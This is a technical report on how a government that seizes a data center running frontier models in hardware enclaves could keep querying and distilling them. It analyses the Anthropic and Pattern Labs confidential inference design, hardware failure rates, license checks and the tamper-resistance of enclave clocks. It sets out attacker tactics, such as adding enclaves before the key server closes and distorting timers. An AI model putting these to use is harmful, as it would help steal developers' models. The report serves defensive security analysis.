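# Seized AI enclaves as query sources for distilling frontier models

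## What a seized enclave is and what its operator can still do

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time. Its value lies in its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that the model needs to run. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers guard them closely. But some of the machines that run frontier models are in buildings and countries that the developers do not control.

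An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a hardware-protected environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or alter. A developer can use one to run a model on someone else's machine without handing over the weights. However, this protection does not determine who can query the model. If the operator, or a government acting through it, takes over the building while the model is running, the weights stay hidden, but the model may keep answering queries. Whoever has taken control can then train their own model on the answers.

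### Why developers run models on hardware they do not control

Electricity is the most basic reason to build AI data centers overseas. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that grid connections take years in parts of the United States, permits are slow, and local opposition to data centers is growing. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* points to the abundant, cheap energy and accommodating rules of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Gulf sovereign wealth also pays for some of the building.

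Customers also have reasons to want models run near them. Answers arrive sooner when inference, the computing that produces them, happens near the user. Some customers also cannot let their data leave the country, or even the building. Dave Driggers, chief executive of the cloud company Cirrascale, told VentureBeat (*Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, 2026) that financial institutions need machines with no outside connection, because regulators expect them to control where everything is.

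The country that hosts the machines gains some power over them. Brookings notes that governments may have lawful authority to make companies disclose data or alter operations. A facility that is costly to relocate also gives its host leverage in a dispute. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns investors about a milder version of the same problem, in which a host state changes the rules after they have committed their money and cannot move the asset.

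### How an enclave keeps the weights from the host

The host is whoever controls the machines, power, network and storage around the enclave. On an ordinary server, data is encrypted on the disk and on the network but sits unencrypted in memory while a program uses it, so anyone with privileged access to the machine can read it there. In an enclave, the processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that it generates internally and never reveals to software, according to the *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, an AI developer that sells enclave-hosted models. A large model also needs graphics processors (GPUs), which enclaves could not include until 2023, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* by the blogger elsiejang1.

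Encryption alone would not protect the weights if the host could load its own program that wrote them to a disk. The developer therefore needs to know what code the enclave is running before it sends anything valuable. It learns this through attestation, a statement about the code that the hardware signs with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The statement identifies the code by its measurement, a cryptographic hash that changes if even a single character of the code changes.

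The weights arrive at the facility encrypted, so the host cannot use them. When the enclave starts, it sends its attestation to a key server, which checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the measurement matches code the developer has approved. If both checks pass, the server releases the decryption key, locked so that only this enclave can open it. The enclave then decrypts the weights into its protected memory, and its serving code (the program that loads the weights, accepts queries and returns outputs) starts running.

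Irregular, a security company that has published a whitepaper on such systems with Anthropic, reports that RAND strongly recommends enclaves, where available, for models that need protection against nation-states. It is less certain how well enclaves withstand physical attacks. The custody firm Vaultody calls them tamper-proof against physical access, a description that RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats. Cohere, which also has a product to sell, lists physical attacks among the remaining risks, along with side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing. Cohere's caution is the better guide here, because a government that holds the building has the hardware and plenty of time. If it breaks the enclave, it has the weights and doesn't need queries, so the threat considered here is the one that remains when the enclave holds.

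### What the host controls after a seizure

A seizure happens when the host, or a government acting through it, takes control of a facility against the developer's will while enclaves are running. An enclave receives its key when it starts, so by the time of the seizure the weights are already decrypted in memory. The developer can tell its key server to refuse all further requests from that site, but this has no effect on enclaves that are already running.

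Shutting an enclave down destroys its memory keys, so a restarted enclave has to request keys from the key server again, and this time it gets none. The host must therefore keep the power and cooling on without a break, and each time an enclave crashes or a component fails, it may lose a working copy of the model that it cannot replace.

While the machines stay up, the host decides a good deal:

- It controls the network, so it can cut the enclave off from the developer, block a shutdown command, or let some messages through and drop others.
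- It controls storage, so it can delete anything the enclave has saved outside its own memory or put back an older version.
- It usually controls the clock. A virtual machine ordinarily takes the time from the computer underneath it, and unless the hardware provides a protected time source, the host can slow the clock down or set it back.
- It controls the traffic of queries and responses. Real users may encrypt their queries so that only the enclave can read them, as Cohere's customers do. The host cannot read those, but it can discard them, send queries of its own and keep every response.

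The host still cannot access the enclave's memory or alter its code, so it cannot copy the weights, retrain the model or remove a filter from the serving code. Any altered program would have to start afresh and pass attestation. Rules that the developer wrote into the serving code before the seizure therefore stay in force, but rules that ran on the developer's own servers no longer apply. The host can use the model if the serving code answers any well-formed request, but it may get no answers if the code requires a valid permission from the developer.

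### From answers to a lasting copy

A query oracle is a model that someone can question at will without seeing its weights. The host can use a seized one directly for anything the model does well, such as software, scientific problems or intelligence analysis. Even a few weeks of this could be worth having for a government that lacks a comparable model, but this use ends when the machines stop.

Distillation makes part of the gain permanent by training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose the host asks the seized model for the final price of an item that costs 80 dirhams, drops by 25 percent and then rises by 25 percent. The model replies that a quarter of 80 is 20, which leaves 60, and that a quarter of 60 is 15, which makes 75. The host saves this exchange, one query with its response, as one training example.

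Training on it uses the same procedure that builds language models in the first place. The student receives the question *x* and has to predict the teacher's reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For a reply of *n* tokens, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the training program computes a loss:

loss = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

Here *p* is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. If the student gives the final "75" a probability of 0.2, that token adds about 1.61 to the loss (using natural logarithms), compared with about 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. The program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, and repeats this over many exchanges. The student learns very little from one sum about discounts, but a large and varied set that includes the working as well as the results can change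 how it handles whole classes of problem. The procedure does not require the teacher's weights.

Direct use and distillation compete for the same machines, since hours spent generating practice problems can't go to the host's real ones. The competition is only partial, because the host can also save exchanges from its real work for distillation, and those cover the tasks it cares about.

### How the host compares with other attackers

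A host with a running enclave has more access to a model than a customer who distills it through its API (the paid interface programs use to query it), but less than a thief who has stolen the weights.

| | API customer | Host with a running enclave | Thief with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it holds | An account | Machines with the model locked inside | A file it can copy |
| What can end its access | The developer closes the account | A power cut, a fault, or a rule in the serving code | Very little |
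| What limits its queries | The developer's prices, caps and bans | The speed of the seized machines and any cap in the serving code | The hardware it can obtain |
| Who can monitor its queries | The developer | Nobody outside the facility | Nobody outside its own premises |
| Whether it can alter the model | Only through retraining services that the developer sells | No | Yes, and it can train away refusals |
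| What it keeps afterwards | Saved exchanges | Saved exchanges | The whole model |

The host gets the same kind of material as an API customer, but the developer can no longer study the host's traffic for signs of distillation, raise the price or close the account. This does not guarantee the host more data, because an API customer with many accounts draws on the developer's whole fleet and gets new models as they come out, while the host has only the captured machines and the model version they were running when seized. One captured server might well yield less than a patient campaign through the API, while a captured campus could yield far more.

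The thief is in a much stronger position than either, because it can run the model on any suitable hardware for as long as it likes, copy it, inspect its internal workings and train it further. How close a host can come to that position depends on how much of a teacher model's ability a student model can learn from the teacher's answers.

### Which frontier models run abroad, and under what protection

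The UAE is the best-documented case. Microsoft (2025) reported that American export licenses had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there, with approval to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. It said it uses these GPUs to serve models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own. OpenAI now lets business customers keep their processing entirely on GPUs inside the country. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* lists the United States and Europe as the only other regions with that option. Eligible API customers can use it too, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*.

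The Emirati government already uses OpenAI's models. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*, a state news agency report from November 2026, describes a government pilot that runs them on GPUs in UAE data centers to check food imports against regulations.

Much larger facilities are coming. Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, is the first phase of a campus led by the Emirati AI company G42. The country's national security adviser controls G42, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, so the host is closely tied to the government. In December, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, were complete.

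Little public information exists about how these sites protect model weights. Microsoft cites the security conditions in its export licenses and a binding agreement with G42 on cybersecurity, physical security, technology transfer and customer checks. Neither Microsoft nor the state news agency's report on OpenAI mentions enclaves. The companies may use enclaves without saying so publicly. If they do not, a government that seized a site could try to take the weights themselves, which would be more serious than the enclave scenario.

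Google is more open about its use of enclaves. It offers its Gemini models on servers that customers buy and install on their own premises, and Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* lists protecting model weights as one purpose of the enclaves. Each installation is a single machine with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. The only model Google Cloud lists for this product is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a light model from 2025 that is well behind Google's current best. If the machine loses contact with Google for more than 30 minutes, the enclaves shut down until contact resumes. A host that cut the connection would therefore lose use of the model within the hour, provided the cutoff works as described and the host cannot tamper with the timer.

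Google also sells a version with no outside connection. SC Media names several Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early adopters of the two versions. Cirrascale began offering a disconnected Gemini server in April 2026, and Driggers told VentureBeat that it holds the full model, "not a cut down version". He said the model is held only in volatile memory and is lost when the power goes off, and that tampering shuts the machine down and leaves it unusable until it goes back to a supplier. A host that only types questions into the machine triggers neither safeguard, because it doesn't interfere with the hardware. A server built to run without Google also cannot depend on a regular signal from Google to keep running.

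As of December 2026, no government or host appears from the public record to have seized a facility in order to use a frontier model running inside it. The closest events are attacks from outside. In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The Straits Times reported that Emirati officials have since considered spreading the campus over several sites and putting parts of it underground. Bombing a data center denies the model to everyone, including the attacker, whereas the kind of seizure discussed here requires a host that wants the machines to keep running.

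## The Anthropic and Pattern Labs enclave design, followed through a seizure

How long a host could keep using a seized model depends largely on the system around the enclave. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a reference design for such a system. The whitepaper is by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. The paper sets out general principles and does not describe a particular facility, so a real deployment may have controls that it leaves out.

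### From encrypted weights to a running model

The developer encrypts the weights before sending them anywhere, commonly with two keys. The first key encrypts the weights, and the second, which stays in the key server, encrypts the first. The encrypted weights can then be stored in ordinary cloud storage, because nobody can read them without the key server.

A program called the loader starts the enclave. The loader and the programs that carry messages in and out run outside the enclave and belong to the host. The enclave has no other connection to the outside world, so the encrypted weights, the users' queries, the model's answers and the enclave's requests to the key server all pass through the host's software.

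To get the key that decrypts the weights, the enclave creates a temporary public and private key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. The key server encrypts the weights' key with that public key, so only the private key, which never leaves the enclave, can decrypt it.

Queries can reach the enclave in two ways. In the simpler one, the host decrypts each user's query and forwards it, so the host sees everything the user sends. In the other, the user's software encrypts the query so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The software can do this with a public key from the enclave's attestation, or through a key service that decrypts only for an enclave running the approved code.

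The serving code is not secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the host to be able to audit it and confirm that it does not leak data from the host's customers. A host planning a seizure could therefore read in advance exactly which requests the code accepts.

### The same parts after a seizure

Suppose a government takes over the facility while 20 enclaves are serving a model, and cuts the developer's connection. The key server is on the developer's premises.

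| Part of the design | What the developer can still do | What the host can do |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights in storage | Nothing about the copies on site | Keep them in case it can decrypt them one day |
| Loader and message programs | Nothing | Block the developer's messages and pass in its own queries |
| Key server | Refuse every new request | Ask for keys, without success |
| Enclaves that already hold the weights | Nothing, unless the serving code already contains a rule that stops them | Query them for as long as they run |
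| Query encryption | Warn users to stop sending data | Read users' queries under the simpler method; under either method, submit its own |

Closing the key server does not affect the 20 running enclaves because they no longer need it. Encrypted cloud disks work the same way. When a server attaches one, it obtains a data key and holds it in dedicated hardware. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that disabling the master key has no immediate effect on that server, but the next attempt to attach the disk fails. A 2026 AWS blog post adds that a disk can run for months or years without contacting the key service.

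A restarted enclave needs the key server. The host cannot reuse a recording of the server's earlier reply, because only the old enclave's private key can decrypt it, and the restart erases that key. Once the developer has closed the key server, the host cannot replace enclaves it loses or add new ones.

Until then, however, the host can add to the 20. In the first hours, it could start enclaves on every spare machine, and each would pass attestation because the code is genuine. A cap on the number of keys released to each site would limit how many it could add.

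The developer also needs a way to shut out only the seized site. The measurement in an attestation can't distinguish that site from others running the same code, because it identifies only the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one key, mainly to limit the damage if a key leaks. Separate keys would also let the developer disable the seized site's key alone.

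### Where the key server should be

The whitepaper allows three locations for the key server. If the server is on the developer's own machine, as in the example, a restart reliably ends the host's access. Cutting the network does not help the host, because an enclave that cannot reach the server gets no key. The drawback is that the developer has to build its own key storage and attestation checks, both of which Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn are difficult to get right.

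The most convenient place to keep the key is the cloud provider's own key service, in an account that belongs to the developer. If a government has seized one building and the provider still runs its key service elsewhere, the developer can disable the key as before. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a provider could bypass the access rules on its own key service and decrypt the weights. If the provider is hostile or acting under compulsion, this is a worse problem for the developer than queries.

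The third possibility is to run the key server inside the enclave at the facility. According to the whitepaper, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this because the key then never leaves protected memory. This arrangement protects the weights best, but it gives the developer the least control over who uses them after a seizure, because the developer cannot shut down a key server in a seized building. While that server runs, it could keep releasing keys to any new enclave with approved code, so the host could restart an enclave that crashes. If the key exists only in memory, the host loses this ability when the key server stops, but if the enclave can save the key in storage that only it can read, the host might regain access even after a complete power cut.

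For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline and connecting it only when an enclave needs to decrypt weights. This would stop a host from adding enclaves in the first hours of a seizure if a person decides when to connect the server, since a server that connects automatically on request would also connect for the host. Either way, the 20 enclaves that already have their weights would keep running.

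### How long an enclave can stay up

If a restart ends the host's access, how long that access lasts depends on how often something forces a restart. There appear to be no public figures on how often this would happen to enclaves in a seized building, but operators of large GPU systems have published failure records.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta training job that used about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or one per server about every 435 days. GPU memory faults were the largest cause, at 23 percent, while host maintenance and system reboots each accounted for about 6 percent.

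A smaller, newer cluster of 63 servers, each with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, failed more often. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures there in 55 days, or one per server about every 204 days. IBM's hardware failure rate of 2 to 5 percent a month, cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026), suggests somewhat slower losses than at either cluster.

A failure that requires rebooting the server would destroy an enclave, but some other failures would not. Resetting a GPU clears its weights, but the part of the enclave on the main processor may survive and, if it still has the key, reload them from storage. At least eight of Lablup's 17 failures were types for which Nvidia prescribes a GPU reset or a reboot.

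A crash in the serving software can be milder still. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) covers 18 weeks of a production service that ran about 150 copies of various models. The operators counted 5,762 in-place restarts, about one per copy every 3.3 days. The median recovery took 3.5 minutes, and most of the failures left the contents of the GPUs intact.

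The effect of a crash therefore depends heavily on the developer's choices. The host loses a few minutes if the serving code can recover inside the same enclave, but loses that copy for good if every crash shuts the enclave down. The whitepaper does not specify which should happen.

A rough calculation shows the difference. If faults occur at random at a constant rate, with an average of *m* days between them, the share of copies still running after *t* days is *e*^(−*t*/*m*). *LUMEN* (2026), a paper on failure recovery, notes that losing one part of a model spread over several servers halts the whole group, so the table also includes a model spread over four servers.

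| What ends the host's use of a copy | Average days between faults | Left after 7 days | Left after 30 days | Left after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any server fault, at the rate in Salpekar and colleagues | 435 | 98% | 93% | 81% |
| Any server fault, at the rate in Lablup | 204 | 97% | 86% | 64% |
| Any fault in a group of four servers, at the 435-day rate | 109 | 94% | 76% | 44% |
| Any crash of the serving software | 3.3 | 12% | About 0.01% | None |

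The first three rows probably understate how long a host would have before a failure destroyed the enclave, because they include network faults and software errors that can stop a training job without destroying an enclave. Failures also tend to recur on the same machines. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators withheld a server from training, so the rest would run longer than the average before failing.

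Events that affect a whole building are harder to predict. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) lists eight system-wide outages in 855 days at Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Network problems caused three, file system problems caused two, maintenance caused two, and one followed a power fluctuation during a tornado. A host could postpone maintenance, and an enclave with its weights already loaded might survive a network or storage fault, but a power failure that outlasted the backup supply would end every enclave in the building at once.

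On these figures, a competent host could expect to keep most of its single-server copies for at least three months if the serving code tolerates crashes. A developer could cut that to days by making every crash fatal to the copy, but this would also disrupt service for its ordinary customers. At the crash rate in the Dynamo data, a service with 150 copies would need about 46 key releases a day, which would be hard to manage if staff had to connect the key server by hand.

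### What the whitepaper's threat list leaves out

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls every machine and network outside the enclave. Their list of threats includes flaws in the enclave hardware and the GPUs, tampering by suppliers, broken cryptography, bugs in the serving code, badly configured key servers and compromised build systems. In each case, the attacker reads or alters something that should be protected. The list does not include a host that leaves the enclave intact and sends it queries.

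The paper omits this case because it covers only threats to the integrity of the code and the confidentiality of the data inside the enclave. A seized enclave can answer its new owner's questions without compromising either, since the code is unchanged and the weights are still secret.

Two of the paper's requirements come close to addressing distillation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic ask for defenses against reverse-engineering a deployed model and extracting its weights and architecture. On a broad reading, this covers attackers who work out a model's parameters from its answers, but distillation does not require the parameters. The paper names no specific defense against either method.

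Anthropic and Pattern Labs also say that the developer must remove a retired enclave's access to keys, mainly to stop attackers from starting an old version with a known flaw. The same step would suit a seized site, but it would only block future key releases.

The whitepaper also describes no step in which the enclave checks who sent a query. The key server checks the enclave before releasing a key, and users can check it before sending data. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), which cites the whitepaper, describes the same two checks and calls them mutual attestation, but both are checks on the enclave. Encrypting queries for the enclave does not identify the sender, since anyone who has the enclave's public key, including the host, can encrypt a query.

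Pattern Labs and Anthropic offer one variant, meant to protect users' privacy, that could also restrict queries. In this variant, the enclave needs a key service to decrypt each user's data. If the developer ran that service, closing it would leave the enclave unable to read new queries. However, the design does not require the developer to run the service.

In normal operation, the missing check may do little harm, because a commercial service ordinarily verifies accounts and payment before a query reaches the model and can do so outside the enclave. After a seizure, only restrictions in the serving code still apply, such as an expiring license or a query counter that survives a restart, and the reference design includes neither.

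### The same boundary in academic research

Researchers who design enclaves for AI models tend to say openly that they don't defend against this threat. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) protects models that run on a user's own phone or laptop. The user controls the whole device apart from the enclave, much as a host controls a seized building. The paper assumes that this user can send any number of queries with any content. It does not try to prevent attacks that rely on queries alone, because such attacks need only a model that works normally. It aims to keep the attacker from learning more than the answers reveal. Once the device has its key, it runs the model without contacting the developer's server again, so the developer can't stop it by withdrawing something it needs.

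Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TEESlice*, assume an attacker who is stronger in one respect because they already have public pretrained models. They tested earlier systems that save time by keeping only part of a model in the enclave and running the rest on an ordinary GPU. Attackers who combined the exposed part with a public model made copies with roughly four times the accuracy of copies made by querying a fully enclosed model, and almost as accurate as copies made with no enclave at all. Enclosing the whole model therefore gave much better protection in these tests, and TEESlice aims to match that protection with less overhead. Li and colleagues say they do not aim to eliminate leakage through the model's outputs.

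Their results are less reassuring for a seized frontier model. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker's queries are limited to less than 1 percent of the number of training examples, and that the model returns only a label, such as the name of the object in a picture. A language model returns whole passages of text, and after a seizure nobody outside the building can limit the queries. The assumption about pretrained models still applies, since a host could start with a capable open-weight model and use the seized one to improve it.

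In September 2026, *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) still excluded attacks that reconstruct a model from collected prompts and responses. It uses an enclave to keep users' prompts private and lists secrecy of the weights as a second goal.

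## License checks inside the serving code, and the clocks they depend on

A license check in the serving code blocks the model from answering unless a valid permission from the developer is present. Because the permission can expire, the check can end a host's use of a seized model without any message from the developer reaching the enclave.

### Why the check belongs in the measured code

The host can delete a license check that runs in ordinary software outside the enclave. If the check runs inside the enclave, the host can't change it while the enclave is running, and an edited copy would have a different measurement, so it wouldn't get a key.

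The host must therefore tamper with what the check reads. To verify the developer's signature on a license, the serving code needs the developer's public key, which must also be in the measured code. If the code loaded the key from a settings file on the host's disk, the host could substitute its own key and sign its own licenses. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against putting the developer's secrets in the enclave's code, since anyone can extract them, but a public key is not a secret. The developer keeps the private key used to sign licenses.

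The developer must also revoke approval for earlier versions of the serving code that lack the check, or the host could start one before the key server closes.

### A license with an expiry date

A simple license could work as follows:

1. The enclave sends its attestation, which contains its temporary public key, to the developer's license server.
2. The server checks the attestation and signs a short file containing that public key and an expiry date.
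3. Before each answer, the serving code checks the signature, confirms that the public key is its own, and compares the expiry date with the current time.
4. Some time before the license expires, the enclave requests a new one.

When an enclave is seized, the developer stops issuing licenses. The host still has the license already in the enclave, but changing its expiry date would invalidate the signature. Licenses from other sites contain the wrong public key, and older licenses from the same enclave expire sooner. Withholding a renewal would only shorten the host's own access. The time is therefore the only input the host can usefully falsify.

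A license of this kind permits the enclave to run but does not restrict who can query it, so while it is valid, the host can send as many queries as the machines can handle. If the host takes over quietly, leaving the network connected and behaving normally, the license will keep renewing automatically until the developer learns from some other source that something is wrong.

Honest customers keep their service through a network failure until the license expires. However, the enclave cannot distinguish a broken cable from a seizure, so a hostile host gets the same grace period. If the developer renews a 30-day license only on its last day, a cable that breaks on day 29 leaves customers with one day of service. Daily renewal would guarantee at least 29 days of service to customers, but also to a host that seized the enclave. A three-day license renewed hourly seems a better compromise, since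 customers could always keep their service through an outage of almost three days and the host would never get more than three.

### A gateway that approves each query

The developer could instead make the enclave answer only queries that a gateway has approved. The gateway is a server that the developer runs outside the host's reach. One way to do this is:

1. The enclave generates a random number and sends it to the gateway.
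2. A customer sends a query to the gateway, which checks the customer's account.
3. The gateway signs the query together with the random number, and sends both to the enclave through the host's network.
4. The serving code verifies the signature, confirms that it issued the number, deletes the number so that it cannot work twice, and answers.

This arrangement needs no clock. Once the gateway stops signing queries, the host cannot get a new one accepted. Replaying an old query fails because the enclave has deleted that query's number. The host can hold back approved queries that were in transit when the seizure began, but each produces only one answer, to a question a customer chose.

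The developer still has to notice the seizure. Until then, the host could open ordinary accounts and send its queries through the gateway, but the developer could monitor, limit and charge for them as it does for any API customer. If the gateway is in the same country as the enclaves, the government could seize it along with the model and sign whatever it liked.

This protection makes the service less reliable, because a network failure stops it at once. Customers also have to wait for a distant server before each answer. For a sense of scale, Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer (2023), in *Triad*, measured an average round trip of about 143 milliseconds to a public time server. Someone waiting for a long answer would hardly notice such a delay, but it removes some of the speed advantage of running a model near its users. Customers who need a machine with no outside connection cannot use a gateway.

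Customers who only need their data to stay in the country could send the gateway a hash of each encrypted query. The gateway would sign the hash, and the query itself would go straight to the enclave. But the developer could then no longer read the queries for signs of distillation.

A gateway could also issue permits that cover every query in the next half hour. The enclave could then keep working through short network faults, but it would need a clock again. Google's connected Gemini servers use a similar compromise and shut down after 30 minutes without contact. A permit for a fixed number of queries would need a protected counter instead of a clock.

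### Elapsed time and the date

A license with an expiry date works only if the enclave can find out the date. Most enclave hardware provides only a timestamp counter, a register in the processor that increases at a steady rate. Dividing the increase by the counter's frequency gives the elapsed time in seconds. At 2.9 billion ticks a second, 30 days is about 7.5 quadrillion ticks. But the counter does not record the date it started.

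The developer can get around this by licensing a length of time. The enclave sends the license server a random number, and the server returns a signed license that contains the number and is valid for 30 days. The serving code then only needs to measure elapsed time.

The 30 days should start when the enclave sends its request. If they started when the license arrived, a host planning a seizure could collect several renewals in advance and deliver them one after another, gaining 30 days from each. With the count starting at the request, a license loses a day of its term for each day the host withholds it. A restart would erase the count, but a restarted enclave has to get its key from the key server again anyway.

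### What became of SGX's trusted clock

Intel once sold hardware with a clock suited to license checks. Its Software Guard Extensions (SGX) create an enclave around a single program. *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel Software Guard Extensions Platform Services* (Cen and Zhang, 2017) describes a clock that has its own battery and runs inside a management engine, a small computer separate from the main processor. An intermediary enclave read this clock and passed the time to other enclaves through encrypted channels.

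The service counted seconds from a reference point and did not supply the date. Each reading came with another value, called an epoch, which changed if the clock had been reset. Cen and Zhang's main example, an offline machine that has to enforce the expiry date on a media license, is close to the present problem.

Intel removed the service from its Linux development kit in version 2.9, according to Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces*. This left SGX programs on Linux servers with no trusted time from Intel's own software. Intel also notes that server hardware lacks the intermediary enclave. Hamidy, Philippaerts and Joosen (2023), in *T3E*, date the removal to 2020 and found no official reason for it. They mention a licensing problem with a Linux driver and Intel's shift of SGX towards servers, which lack that management engine, as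 possible explanations.

As a substitute, Intel suggested in a reply on the Intel Community forum that the enclave use an encrypted connection to a trusted time server. Whoever has seized the building can cut this connection or slow it down. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the trustworthiness of digital clocks, points out that encryption protects the contents of network messages but does not prevent untrusted software from delaying them.

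SGX programs can still use the processor's timestamp counter, but it has limited protection against tampering. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) explains that first-generation SGX enclaves have to request the value from the operating system, which can return a false one. Newer enclaves can read the counter directly, but the host can interrupt the enclave, change the counter, and then resume it.

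### The clocks in newer enclaves

Large models are more likely to run in enclaves that protect a whole virtual machine, such as Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's SEV-SNP. Both can protect the counter from the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines.

In TDX, each virtual machine has its own counter, which starts at zero when the host creates the machine. Nakajima, an Intel engineer, explains that the host chooses the counter's frequency at that point, from 100 megahertz to 10 gigahertz, and cannot change the scaling afterwards. Bettinger and colleagues report that if the host shifts the counter while the machine is paused, the hardware detects the change and returns an error when the machine tries to resume.

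The host's choice of frequency is harmless if the serving code uses the true figure. If the code accepted a false figure from the host, it could treat a 100-megahertz counter as a 10-gigahertz one and measure one day for every hundred that passed. A patch posted to the Xen mailing list in August 2026 makes Linux ignore a manually entered frequency in a TDX machine when trusted firmware supplies one.

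AMD's protection is an optional feature called Secure TSC. Without it, a malicious hypervisor can stop the virtual machine's counter from advancing, according to Dadhania (2023), in *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests*. With it, the virtual machine calculates its time as

counter value = scale × hardware counter + offset

and keeps the scale and offset in encrypted memory. The host can set the frequency before launch, but the virtual machine can read the effective frequency from a register that the hypervisor cannot access, as Chaturvedi and Dadhania explain in *KVM*, a patch for Linux hosts. The serving code should check that Secure TSC is on before it requests the key to the weights.

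An AWS Nitro Enclave gets its attestation, which includes the date and time, from AWS's own hypervisor. A customer who rents the server cannot change this timestamp, but someone who controls the hypervisor presumably could. Nitro would therefore protect a dated license well against a hostile tenant, but much less well against a government that could compel AWS to change its software.

| Enclave | Time available | What the host can alter |
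|---|---|---|
| SGX with Intel's former service | Seconds since a reference point | It can delay readings, but a reset changes the epoch |
| SGX on current Linux servers | Processor counter | The counter's value and apparent speed, during interruptions |
| TDX | Counter that starts at zero | The frequency, before launch only |
| SEV-SNP without Secure TSC | Counter under the hypervisor's control | Its value and speed, at any time |
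| SEV-SNP with Secure TSC | Protected counter | The frequency, before launch only |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Date and time from AWS's hypervisor | Nothing from a rented server; probably everything with control of the hypervisor |

A protected counter does not protect every function that uses time. Virtual machines also have a timer that interrupts a program at a set moment. According to a May 2026 patch on the Xen mailing list, a malicious hypervisor could run this timer at the wrong frequency and change the frequency at any time. The serving code should therefore read the counter before every answer instead of relying on the timer to stop it on day 30.

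### Research systems for trusted time

Most research on trusted time has tried to fix timekeeping in SGX. Researchers report far better accuracy than a 30-day license needs, so accuracy matters less here than how much a host can distort each clock.

*Securing Time in Untrusted Operating Systems with TimeSeal* (2019) describes a system that added a finer clock to Intel's time service, improving the resolution from one second to under a millisecond. TimeSeal kept errors in elapsed time to milliseconds even when the operating system was hostile. It used several counting threads to make it harder for the host to pause the right one. However, it still took its basic time from Intel's service, which Intel has since removed.

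T3E uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers. An outside time authority supplies the date once, at setup, and signed readings from the chip then move the clock forward. On the three machines Hamidy and colleagues tested, a reading took between about 30 and 400 milliseconds on average. Because the host can delay readings on their way to the enclave, T3E lets the program use each one only a limited number of times. The limit is the average time between readings divided by the average time per use. For example, if a reading arrives every 400 milliseconds and each use takes one millisecond, the program can use each reading 400 times before it has to wait for the next.

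This works best for a busy program with a steady load. A language model may spend many seconds on one answer and receive few queries at night, so a limit that suits its busiest hours would let the host freeze the clock for long periods when few queries arrive. The TPM's owner, which after a seizure is the host, can also configure the TPM's clock to run up to 32.5 percent fast or slow, according to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025).

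Triad, a system designed by Fernandez and colleagues, uses three enclaves to keep time. Each one tracks time with its processor's counter and marks its time as unreliable after any interruption. It then takes a fresh time from one of the other two, or from an outside server if all three have been interrupted. The enclaves also measure how long a known set of instructions takes, and shut down if the result differs from the counter by more than 5 percent. Each clock's average error was under half a millisecond, and the largest single error was about 28 milliseconds.

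Bettinger and colleagues rebuilt Triad and tested it under attack, which Fernandez and colleagues had not done. Triad measures the speed of its counter using an outside server that waits for a requested time before replying, so a host that delays some of the replies can corrupt the measurement. Bettinger's team added 100 milliseconds to the one-second replies, which made one enclave's clock lose 91 milliseconds every second. The instruction test did not catch this because the counter was running normally and only the conversion from ticks to seconds was wrong.

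TriHaRd, their replacement, measures the counter over a longer period and checks each enclave's clock against an outside time source and some of its neighbors. An enclave that fails these checks stops supplying the time. In normal use, the clocks stayed within a millisecond of the reference and were available about 99.98 percent of the time. When the researchers attacked one of the three enclaves by slowing its clock, its error stayed under 130 microseconds, but its availability fell to 60 percent.

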